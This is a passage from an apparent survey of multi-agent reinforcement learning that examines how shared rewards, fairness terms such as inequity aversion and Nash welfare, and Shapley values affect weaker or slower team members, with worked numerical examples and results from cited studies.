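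Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two jobs, and the team's reward is the lower of the two job scores. If a job's score is the sum of the squares of the agents' efforts, two specialists score 1 on each job, while two generalists, who split their effort evenly, score 0.5. If the score is the sum of the square roots, the specialists still score 1 but the generalists score 1.41. A shared reward favors fixed roles in the first case and equal roles in the second.

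When abilities differ, a shared reward can also determine which member gets which role. In the previous section's cleaning example, the team loses 0.9 apples for each step the fast agent spends cleaning and 0.1 for each step the slow agent does. If both clean equally well, the shared reward is highest when the slow agent does all the cleaning. The slow agent then receives the same reward as its partner but never picks an apple.

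### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also leave a member with nothing useful to do. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem. After one agent learns a useful policy, the second agent's experiments tend to get in the way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do little.

In one example, a football team of two is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots are less likely to score than its partner's, and the weaker player learns not to shoot. Suppose the better player scores from 30% of its shots and the weaker one from 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to its partner, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. Passing is the right choice for now, but a player that never shoots won't improve.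 Even if practice would raise its rate to 40%, neither player would find out. A shared reward can therefore make a small early difference in skill permanent, even if neither player wants to hold the other back.

Independent learners have a related problem when they share a reward. An agent may receive points for something its teammate did out of sight. If the agent was standing still at the time, its estimate of the value of standing still goes up.

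Sunehag and colleagues proposed dividing the credit during training. Each agent $i$ has a network that estimates a value $\tilde{Q}_i$ from what that agent has observed, $h^i$, and its action, $a^i$. The sum of these values has to predict the whole team's future reward:

$$Q(h^1,\dots,h^d, a^1,\dots,a^d) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i).$$

When the prediction is wrong, training adjusts every agent's network. Although no agent receives its own reward, the networks gradually learn which agent's observations predict which points. In Fetch, a game where two players carry items back to a base, one player's value rose shortly before it delivered an item, while its partner's stayed almost flat.

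Across seven two-player tasks, this method did much better than either independent learners with a team reward or a single learner that controlled both players. But in a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, the lazy-agent problem returned unless the two players shared network weights. Shared weights help because whatever one player learns, the other learns too. They also make the players interchangeable in the same sense as the pursuers with identical networks.

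The same remedy, sharing weights between the players' networks, worked badly when the players were unequal. In a game called Checkers, a wall of lemons separates two players from some apples. One player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and loses 10 for each lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. The team does best if the second player eats the lemons to clear a path and leaves all the apples to its partner. The tenfold difference in rewards caused the trouble with shared weights, although letting the networks exchange information helped.

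Checkers is a rare test of a shared reward with a weaker member, meaning one that earns less for the same act. Under the best plan, that member gets the same reward as its partner but has to collect all the lemons.

Researchers have also tried to detect laziness. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) estimates whether what an agent observes is causally related to the team's reward, and penalizes the agent if it isn't. This improved both the team's results and the agents' individual abilities. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) built policies that first estimate human-readable facts, such as where a teammate is. A researcher can tell how lazy an agent is by changing these estimates and seeing how much the team's performance suffers.

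A penalty for contributing little can correct an agent that has learned to do less than it could, but it only punishes a weak agent that is already contributing as much as it can.

### Laziness in language-model teams

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in teams of language models trained to solve mathematics problems. They studied an existing system called ReMA, in which a "meta-thinking" agent that plans the solution takes turns with a "reasoning" agent that carries out the steps. Both agents use the same model with different instructions, so neither is inherently weaker. The only reward depends on the final answer, and training gives every turn the same credit.

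To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything the agent wrote in one step and measured how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. A small change means the blocked step contributed little.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoning agent often returned a blank or copied the planner's text. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6% but didn't restore the reasoning agent's influence.

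Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns, $T$. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn counts for 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Training therefore more strongly reinforces the choices that led to the shorter conversation, unless the rest of the update for the longer one is at least twice as large. Conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula gave their turns more weight.

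The paper also states that the formula penalizes a short failure less than a long one. This seems backwards, since dividing the penalty by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger. The explanation works only for conversations that succeed.

Their fix, Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

- It removes the division by $T$.
- It adds credit for influence, averaged over steps from different conversations that express nearly the same idea.
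- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this when it makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The table gives average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Training | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA pair | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR pair | 58.4% | 62.5% |

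With a lazy partner, the pair did worse than a single trained agent. With the fix, both agents' influence grew during training and the pair did better than the single agent. On the OlympiadBench problems, the smaller pair scored 52.3% with the full method. It scored 47.9% when Zhang and colleagues restored the division by $T$ and 45.3% when they left out the credit for influence, so correcting the formula was not enough by itself.

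Rewarding influence may not suit a pair of unequal models, because a weak partner can also influence the next step by making a mistake. The reward for the final answer would discourage this, but these experiments didn't test it.

Few methods for language-model teams measure contributions this closely. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, catalogued 84 works up to May 2026. Ten used shared rewards and fifteen used hybrid ones, but only one explicitly estimated how the result would have changed without a particular message. (Methods based on the Shapley value, which a later section covers, estimate each member's contribution by comparing groups with and without it.)

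### Sharing only part of the reward

As a team grows, its agents find it harder to tell which actions earned a shared reward. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that large teams do worse than smaller ones for this reason, although some team structures help agents to specialize.

One response is to share less. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2023), Radke, Larson and Brecht gave each agent a "credo", a set of three weights that add up to 1:

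$$R_i^{\text{cr}} = \psi\, IR_i + \phi\, TR_i + \omega\, SR_i.$$

Here $IR_i$ is the agent's own reward, $TR_i$ is its team's average reward and $SR_i$ is the whole population's average reward. Six equally able agents, in three teams of two, played Cleanup with 21 combinations of weights, and each combination had eight runs. All six agents had the same credo in every run.

Agents with purely individual rewards did worst, but partial sharing worked better than full sharing. When agents shared rewards fully ($\omega = 1$), four typically cleaned the river and only two picked apples. When they put a weight of 0.2 on their own rewards and 0.8 on the population's, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward rose by 33%, from 230.3 to 305.5.

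Under full sharing, an agent receives a sixth of a point for each apple, whoever picks it. A cleaner already gets a steady reward from the two pickers, so it has little reason to learn to pick. With the 0.2 weight, an agent receives $0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33$ points for an apple it picks itself and 0.13 for one that another agent picks. Picking now brings noticeably more reward, but a cleaner still receives enough from the others' apples to keep cleaning.

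Cleaners can gain when agents keep some self-interest, even though the rewards are no longer shared equally. In the typical runs that Radke and colleagues describe, two pickers took about 700 apples each under full sharing, which gives every agent about 233 points. With some self-interest, four pickers took about 600 each. By the formula, each picker then receives 440 points and each cleaner 320. Equality falls from 1 to about 0.93, but each cleaner receives over a third more than under full sharing.

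Sharing mostly within the small teams worked nearly as well. With weights of 0.2 on the agent's own reward and 0.8 on its team's, the average was 299.4, because two of the three teams each supplied a cleaner. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, only one team reliably supplied one, and the average fell to 249.8.

Sharing rewards within teams even helped outsiders in a simpler game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Radke and colleagues put 25 agents into five teams and paired them at random for rounds of the game. Agents that shared rewards only with their team learned to cooperate with teammates, and nearly all of them also cooperated with everyone else, although the researchers calculated that they had an incentive to defect. The researchers suggest that the strong positive feedback from playing teammates carried over to other opponents.

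These results don't show how much self-interest is safe when one agent is slow. Any weight on an agent's own reward restores some of the fast agent's motive to take apples from the slow one. In the worked example, with a weight of 0.2 on the agent's own reward and 0.8 on the pair's average, removing the slow rival frees 4.17 apples for the shooter. Each is worth only 0.2 points more to the shooter than if the rival had picked it, for a total gain of 0.83 points. If the team lost all 1.33 apples while the shooter aimed, the shooter would lose 0.8 points, so removing the rival would leave it only slightly better off.

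### A collective bonus and one key

Agents can fail to help a partner even when they lose nothing by helping and earn a bonus for it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, describes a small grid world with two agents, a locked door for each, and only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door. If both doors open, each agent receives another point. The first agent to use the key should therefore drop it for the other.

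Each agent sees only the squares around it. When it finds the key, it can't tell whether its partner has already used the key and left it there, which is why Malenfant and Richards call this a "hidden gift".

Agents trained with each of nine learning methods, including value decomposition and several versions of PPO, opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With several of the methods, the agents had almost stopped dropping the key. The PPO agents still learned to open their own doors, but those trained with value decomposition largely failed at that too.

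The agents had a clear incentive to share the key, but they had trouble learning from it. Dropping the key earns a reward only if the partner then finds it and opens the other door, which an untrained partner rarely does. An agent that drops the key too early also loses the reward for its own door. Early in training, dropping the key therefore looks useless or harmful.

Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Telling them which action they had just taken helped one method, a plain policy-gradient learner, because its memory could then link dropping the key to the later bonus, but its success varied widely. Malenfant and Richards made it steadier by adding a correction that accounts for the bonus depending on a partner that is also learning. The most stable version used only the agent's own policy, but it required the designer to separate the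 individual reward from the collective one. LOLA, which predicts a partner's learning, reached similar typical success rates but was less stable.

The two agents were equally fast, so either could find the key first. A slower agent would usually reach it second, and would earn nothing whenever its partner kept the key.

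## Can agents be trained to care about fair outcomes?

A shared reward gives both apple pickers ten points whether they split the apples nine to one or five to five, so neither agent has a reason to prefer the even split. Researchers have tried two ways of giving them one. Some add a term to each agent's reward that depends on how the others are doing. Others choose a formula that scores how the apples are divided among the whole group, and train the group to maximize that score.

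Both approaches have made groups of equal agents more cooperative. The first backfired when Demir and colleagues tried it on unequal agents. Some of the agents with low rewards gave up, and others attacked those with high rewards. Corrections removed most of this behavior, but nobody has tested them on an agent whose only disadvantage is being slow.

### Envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, and that they mind being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues adapted this idea, called inequity aversion, to learning agents. In a group of $N$, agent $i$ receives

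$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's ordinary reward. The weight $\alpha$ penalizes it for being behind others (envy), and $\beta$ penalizes it for being ahead (guilt). The comparison uses smoothed rewards,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

because two agents rarely pick apples in the same step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, an apple counts as 1 when an agent picks it and as 0.32 ten steps later.

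Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five equal agents. With guilt, two agents in Cleanup regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group harvested far more than selfish agents did. An agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, since this grows apples for the others. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but it worked better than guilt in Harvest. A single envious agent could keep the harvest sustainable by fining agents that picked too much, although the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines.

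Much of the benefit comes from timing. The fairness penalty arrives almost immediately after overpicking, long before the harm to the group, so it works as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, it stopped helping.

Agents with guilt were also easy to exploit. Guilt produced cooperation only when a large part of the group had it, so a fast, selfish agent would probably do well among such agents.

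### A target for the ratio

Social value orientation comes from psychology and describes how a person prefers to divide resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several orientations. A competitive person tries to maximize the gap between their own outcome and other people's, a prosocial person tries to maximize everyone's combined outcome, and an altruistic person tries to maximize what others get.

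McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the orientation as an angle. If the other agents earn $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, agent $i$ observes the angle $\theta_i$ and receives the reward $u_i$:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\right|.$$

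The angle is 0° when only agent $i$ earns reward, 45° when it earns as much as the others on average, and 90° when only the others earn reward. The target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the agent's preferred angle, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty for deviating from it.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations the agents had different targets, but they were otherwise equal. The table gives average total rewards.

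| Targets in the population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The 45° target is meant to produce equality, but it achieved almost nothing in Cleanup. Five agents can meet it whether they all earn a lot or next to nothing. The purely altruistic populations earned much more but were less equal than most of the others, because a small share of their members collected most of the rewards. The mixed populations did best in Cleanup, perhaps because some agents have to be willing to eat the apples.

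### What happened when pay was unequal

Demir and colleagues tested both preferences in the unequal games described in the first section, with ten training runs for each condition. In the version of Harvest where some agents received 0.5 points per apple and others 1.5, the lower-reward agents stopped moving under inequity aversion, and the higher-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

A two-agent example shows how this could happen. Suppose a low-paid and a high-paid agent pick apples at exactly the same rate, which gives them smoothed rewards of 2 and 6. With $\alpha = 5$, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the low-paid agent's penalty is

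$$5 \times (6 - 2) = 20$$

on every step. That is forty times what it earns from an apple, although neither agent has taken more than its share. With $\beta = 0.05$, the high-paid agent loses only 0.2.

According to the formula, the agent with the lower reward should keep picking, because one more apple raises its smoothed reward to 2.5 and cuts the penalty to 17.5. Standing still is therefore more likely a failure to learn than a sensible response. The penalty is large whatever the agent does and varies with its neighbour's luck, so the agent may never detect the small benefit of picking an apple.

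Shooting the high-paid agent would remove the penalty much faster. Once that agent was out of the game, its smoothed reward would fall from 6 to below 2 within ten steps.

Under social value orientation, the low-paid agents apparently learned to shoot the high-paid ones. Demir and colleagues set everyone's target to 45°, which represents equal rewards. With rewards of 2 and 6, the low-paid agent's angle is about 72° and the high-paid agent's is about 18°, so both miss the target by the same amount. But only the low-paid agent can get closer to it by shooting the other. The two types fired equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-paid agents were targeting them. The preference for equality gave the weaker members a reason to exclude the stronger ones. Even so, the group fought less and earned more than under inequity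 aversion.

In the version of Harvest where five agents had a wider beam, inequity aversion improved returns, peace and sustainability but widened the gap between those five agents and the others.

Demir and colleagues also tested two unequal versions of Coins. In the first, one player earned 0.5 points per coin and lost 1 point to each theft, while the other earned 1.5 and lost 3. Selfish players averaged zero, as in the ordinary game. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though less from the player with the larger rewards, and social value orientation helped only a little. In the second version, whenever one particular player stole a coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. When both players were selfish, the partner took most of those coins, so stealing left the thief worse off. Inequity aversion and social value orientation both did better than selfish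 learning in this version.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

Demir and colleagues made three corrections to both methods. They first rescaled each agent's smoothed reward by the lowest and highest values that agent had reached:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}.$$

If the low-paid agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 4 and the high-paid agent's from 0 to 12, then rewards of 2 and 6 both become 0.5, and the penalty of 20 disappears.

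They also multiplied each agent's fairness weights by a number $\phi_i$ that depended on its type, so that agents with more influence had a stronger social motive. For inequity aversion in Harvest, $\phi_i$ was 6 for high-paid and wide-beam agents and 4 for the rest.

After the last correction, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent instead keeps an estimate of how well every other agent is doing. It updates the estimate when that agent comes into view, and for agents out of sight it copies the most recent estimate held by a visible neighbour.

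With all three corrections, both types of agent in the unequal-pay Harvest actively cooperated. They fought less than under ordinary inequity aversion, and low-paid agents no longer singled out high-paid ones under social value orientation. The gap between standard and wide-beam agents also closed. In Coins with unequal pay, corrected inequity aversion led both players to take only their own coins. In the other version of Coins, both corrected methods led to cooperation sooner.

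Demir and colleagues tested the corrections only together, so we don't know how much each contributed. They also chose the values of $\phi_i$ by hand, which requires a designer to know in advance which agents are stronger.

A more worrying weakness of the rescaling is that it compares an agent with the best it *has* done, which may be far below what it *could* do. Suppose faster rivals have always beaten a slow agent to the trees, and its smoothed reward has never risen above 0.5. Whenever it reaches 0.5, its rescaled reward is 1, the highest possible score, so its neighbours receive no guilt penalty. The correction that spares an agent with low rewards from an envy penalty can therefore also hide exclusion. An agent that had plenty of apples early in training would be safer, because the formula would still compare its later rewards with that higher level.

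### Altruism and fairness together

Altruism can get the work done but leave one agent doing all of it, while a desire for equality can be satisfied when nobody works. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two in one formula:

$$u = \left(a R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

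$R$ is an agent's future return, and $a$ is the weight the agent puts on itself. With $\rho = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum, and a lower $\rho$ gives more importance to whichever agent has less. The Cleanup experiments used $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. With these settings, an agent values four apples each at 4, but ten for itself and none for its partner at only 0.02. It values three for itself and six for its partner at 4.9, because it puts more weight on its partner than on itself.

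Wei and colleagues trained two equal agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean fail. With the combined preference, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. With inequity aversion, both cleaned in only two, and with selfish or shared rewards, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. The pair earned 0.31 points a step with the combined preference, compared with 0.18 with a shared reward and 0.14 with inequity aversion.

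Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, used logarithms instead:

$$u_i = \log R_i + a \sum_{j \neq i} \log R_j.$$

An extra apple raises the logarithm of an agent's return more when the agent has few apples. If two agents have returns of nine and one, the next apple counts about 6.6 times as much for the poorer agent as for the richer one.

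Xu and colleagues also worked out how much agents must care about each other before two equal players can cooperate stably. When defecting is tempting ($T > R$), the condition is

$$a \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

For the game of Chicken in the first section, with $R = 3$, $S = 1$ and $T = 4$, the threshold is about 0.26.

They then trained seven equally able agents in Cleanup. With $a = 1$, the group ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. When the agents maximized the plain sum of rewards, they ate about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. Training lasted just 300,000 steps, so agents maximizing the plain sum might have caught up with more training. Among the groups trained with logarithms, $a = 0.7$ gave the largest harvest and $a = 1$ one of the smallest. Radke and colleagues similarly found that a little self-interest improved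 on full sharing.

### Judging others by one's own experience

Most fairness terms require agents to know one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the same model to what it sees happen to another agent to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place.

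Some versions also estimate the rewards other agents can expect next. This matters in Cleanup, where an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing yet but will soon have apples to eat. Agents that look only at past rewards see it as far behind.

Mohamed and colleagues trained five equal agents in Cleanup and repeated each condition eight times. Altruistic agents that knew the others' true rewards produced the most apples (1,530), but the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. When altruistic agents instead adjusted their policies using their own estimates, the poorest earned 83.

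The fairest result came from inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and looked ahead. Each took about a fifth of the apples, did about a fifth of the cleaning, and earned about 270. Their total earnings were about 12% below the altruists'. The poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent did under inequity aversion with true rewards.

This result depended on the agents seeing the whole map. When they could see only the area around them, looking ahead made inequity-averse agents react to inequalities that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed. The altruistic agents that directly adjusted their policies kept cooperating.

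In another test, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points and the other three valued it at 1, which made those three the weaker members. For each type of preference, the best method based on estimates left the poorest agent better off than the method based on true rewards did, and the total return was similar. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high.

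### Formulas that score a division

A designer can also directly define what counts as a good outcome for the group, using a formula called a welfare function. If two agents can end up with 10 and 0 apples, 6 and 3, or 4 and 4, the choice of function determines which outcome counts as best.

| Division | Sum | Nash welfare (product) | Maximin (lowest return) | Generalized Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
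| 10, 0 | **10** | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 6, 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 | **4.2** |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** | 4.0 |

The sum of the agents' returns doesn't depend on how they are divided. Maximin depends only on the return of the worst-off agent. Nash welfare is the product of the returns, so it is zero if any agent gets nothing. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which Xu and colleagues' agents do when $a = 1$.

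Maximizing Nash welfare is also known as proportional fairness, because no alternative to the chosen outcome has percentage gains that outweigh its percentage losses. If the outcome changes from (6, 3) to (4, 4), the first agent loses 33% and the second gains 33%, so the net change is zero. If it changes to (10, 0) instead, the first agent gains 67% but the second loses 100%.

The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. The table uses 0.6 for the lower return and 0.4 for the higher. The outcome (4, 4) would score highest if the weight on the lower return were above two thirds, and (10, 0) would score highest if it were below four sevenths.

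### Training a group to divide fairly

Agents that learn separately have trouble maximizing some of these formulas. Jiang and Lu tried maximin in the game where four identical agents compete for one square. Each agent was trained to maximize the lowest long-run return in the group, but no agent could change that return much on its own.

Their own method, FEN, gives each agent a separate objective. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s average reward so far and $\bar u$ is the group's average, the agent receives

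$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\epsilon + \left|u_i/\bar u - 1\right|},$$

where $c$ is the largest reward an agent can get in one step and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The numerator rewards a productive group, and the denominator penalizes an agent for being above *or* below average. Because one policy struggles to pursue both aims, each agent has a controller that switches between several policies. One of these maximizes ordinary reward, and the others learn varied behavior, such as getting out of the way.

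*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared FEN with SOTO, a method that trains agents to maximize a welfare function such as the generalized Gini. Six years later, *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods on the same game. The table shows the share of steps in which any agent held the square, and the shares of the worst-off and best-off agents.

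| Test | Method | Square in use | Worst-off | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Selfish agents | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 2020 | FEN | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 2020 | SOTO, generalized Gini | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2026 | Selfish agents | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 2026 | FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 2026 | SOTO, generalized Gini | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 2026 | FEN with equity constraint | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

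In the 2020 test, SOTO came close to an equal split and kept the square in use 91% of the time, but in the 2026 test it was no fairer than selfish learning. Such a large difference probably comes from how the researchers set up or tuned the method, so neither result reliably predicts what a new user would get. FEN also did much worse in the 2020 comparison when agents had to learn with only local information, with the worst-off agent's share falling from 0.15 to 0.04.

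The equity constraint in the last row is Nguyen and colleagues' own proposal. It allows each agent's return $x_i$ to differ from the group's mean $\bar x$ by up to a fraction $\tau$ of that mean, and counts only the excess:

$$e_i = \max\left(|x_i - \bar x| - \tau \bar x,\; 0\right).$$

The score $H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - \bar e|$, where $\bar e$ is the average excess, measures how unevenly the excess is spread over the agents. Training penalizes the group for this score, and the penalty's weight rises while the score is above a set limit and falls once the score is below it.

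Nguyen and colleagues also added the constraint to several methods in Jiang and Lu's Matthew-effect game, where the ten agents differ in size and speed. The constraint generally raised the worst-off agent's outcome while keeping the total about the same. This is some of the most direct evidence that a fairness objective can help agents that start out weaker.

But the score, as Nguyen and colleagues define it, is flawed because it can be zero when the division is unequal. If one agent gets ten apples and the other none, both are equally far from the mean, so their excesses are the same and $H$ is zero. It is zero for any division between two agents, and also when two agents out of four get ten apples each and the other two get nothing. In one of their proofs, they use a version that counts only agents above the mean, which avoids the problem.

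### Do fairness rewards level down?

A problem with fairness rewards that penalize gaps in outcomes is that agents can satisfy them by making the better-off worse off, without helping anyone.

FEN's reward can favor waste over an unequal split. Suppose a fast agent picks nine apples and a slow agent picks one, the most it can. With $c = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each receives a reward of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. If the fast agent also picks just one apple and leaves the rest to rot, each receives $0.1/0.1 = 1$. Jiang and Lu proved that the best policies under their reward waste nothing and divide resources equally, but the proof assumes that other agents can use whatever one agent gives up, which a slow agent may not be able to do.

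Inequity aversion has the same problem if guilt is too strong. In a single-step game, an agent that is ahead refuses a free apple only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. With smoothed rewards, the apple keeps adding to the agent's lead on later steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ the total penalty for one apple is about $8.5\beta$. An agent that stays ahead is therefore worse off picking an apple if $\beta$ exceeds about 0.12. This probably helps explain why Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating.

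Envy can cause even larger losses. In a version of Harvest with 50-point fines, Mohamed and colleagues' seven inequity-averse agents ended with a total reward of −1,935 when they knew one another's true rewards.

How a fairness formula treats time also matters. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, define egalitarianism by how far each agent's reward is from the group's average at each step. When only one of four agents can use a resource at a time, taking turns scores no better than letting one agent keep it, and the only way to improve the score is to leave the resource idle. Dong and colleagues avoid much of this risk by giving the term a tenth of the weight they give to the group's average reward. Agents can choose whether to join their scheme, which nudges members' policies towards shared ones, and those that stayed out earned less. Groups using the scheme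 collected more in total than groups using FEN or SOTO in the three games they compared.

The objection is much weaker against the welfare functions in the table of divisions. If the fast agent throws away apples that the slow agent can't use, the sum and the generalized Gini fall, Nash welfare falls unless someone has nothing, and maximin doesn't improve. A designer who wants to help a weak member without rewarding waste should therefore score what each agent gets rather than the gaps between agents.

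Fairness can also increase a group's total output, as Wei and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found. Their agents were equally able, though, so a group lost output whenever some members stood idle or never learned to harvest. When one agent is much slower, giving it an equal role is likely to lose the group more output. Grupen and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Making pursuers interchangeable reduced captures, and the reduction grew as the whole team got slower.

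Even under Nash welfare, helping a very weak agent slightly can require a large loss to a strong one. If the fast agent has nine apples and the slow one has a tenth of an apple, the product is 0.9. Cutting the fast agent to five apples to give the slow one two tenths raises the product to 1.0, even though the fast agent loses four apples and the slow one gains only a tenth. Maximin would allow any loss to the fast agent as long as it still had at least as much as the slow one. Sun and colleagues' shrinking reward avoids such extreme sacrifices because it lets the strong agent take as much as it wants first, but it doesn't guarantee the weak agent anything.

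A related objection is that fairness rewards penalize competent agents, as when the agents that received smaller rewards shot those that received larger ones. Demir and colleagues' rescaling is one answer. Another is to use Nash welfare, because multiplying all of one agent's rewards by a constant never changes which division maximizes Nash welfare.

Whether a formula *should* ignore differences in how much reward agents get for the same item depends on what the reward stands for. Suppose two agents divide ten apples, and the first gets 0.5 points per apple while the second gets 1.5. Maximizing the sum of their points gives all ten apples to the second agent. Maximizing Nash welfare gives them five each. Maximin gives 7.5 to the first and 2.5 to the second, so that both get 3.75 points. If the points are just different units, five each seems fair. If they mean that an apple feeds the first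 agent only a third as well, an equal split leaves it less well fed than the second, and of the three formulas, only maximin makes up for this.

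## What do cooperative-game methods give a weaker member?

A welfare function scores a division of the apples regardless of who helped to produce them. Cooperative game theory bases the division on what each group of agents could earn without the others. A slow agent then receives something if it adds something to the group, but nothing if it doesn't, however much it needs. When it does contribute, its faster companions may have no reason to leave it out.

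Researchers have mostly used ideas from cooperative game theory to decide how much credit each member of a team gets during training. Most of their methods assume a single reward for the whole team, so they don't by themselves restrain agents with independent rewards. Some researchers have also studied self-interested agents that choose their own partners, including agents of unequal strength.

### Coalitions and their values

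A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ agents and a value $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, which is any group of one or more of the agents. The value is the most the group can earn without help from anyone outside it. Three agents can form seven coalitions, and ten can form 1,023.

Suppose A and B are fast and C is slow.

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 6 |
| C alone | 1 |
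| A and B | 14 |
| A and C, or B and C | 9 |
| All three | 18 |

C produces little alone but increases what the others produce. A and C together make 9, two more than they would make separately, and when C joins A and B, the group's output rises from 14 to 18. The remaining question is how to divide the 18.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to decide how much each agent receives, now called the Shapley value. When agents join a group one at a time, the amount each adds on joining is called its marginal contribution. This amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value gives each agent its average marginal contribution over every possible joining order.

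| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| **Average** | **7.67** | **7.67** | **2.67** |

In general, agent $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

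where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole group's value.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the agents play two games, each agent's share of the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

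The null-player axiom is the one that can leave a weak member with nothing. If C made nothing alone and added nothing to A, to B or to the pair, its share would be zero. The formula also doesn't include need, so a share of 2.67 apples would be too small for an agent that must eat three to keep working.

### The core

A division can satisfy these axioms and still give some of the agents a reason to leave. The core is the set of divisions that give no subgroup such a reason. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s share, a division is in the core when

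$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \geq v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

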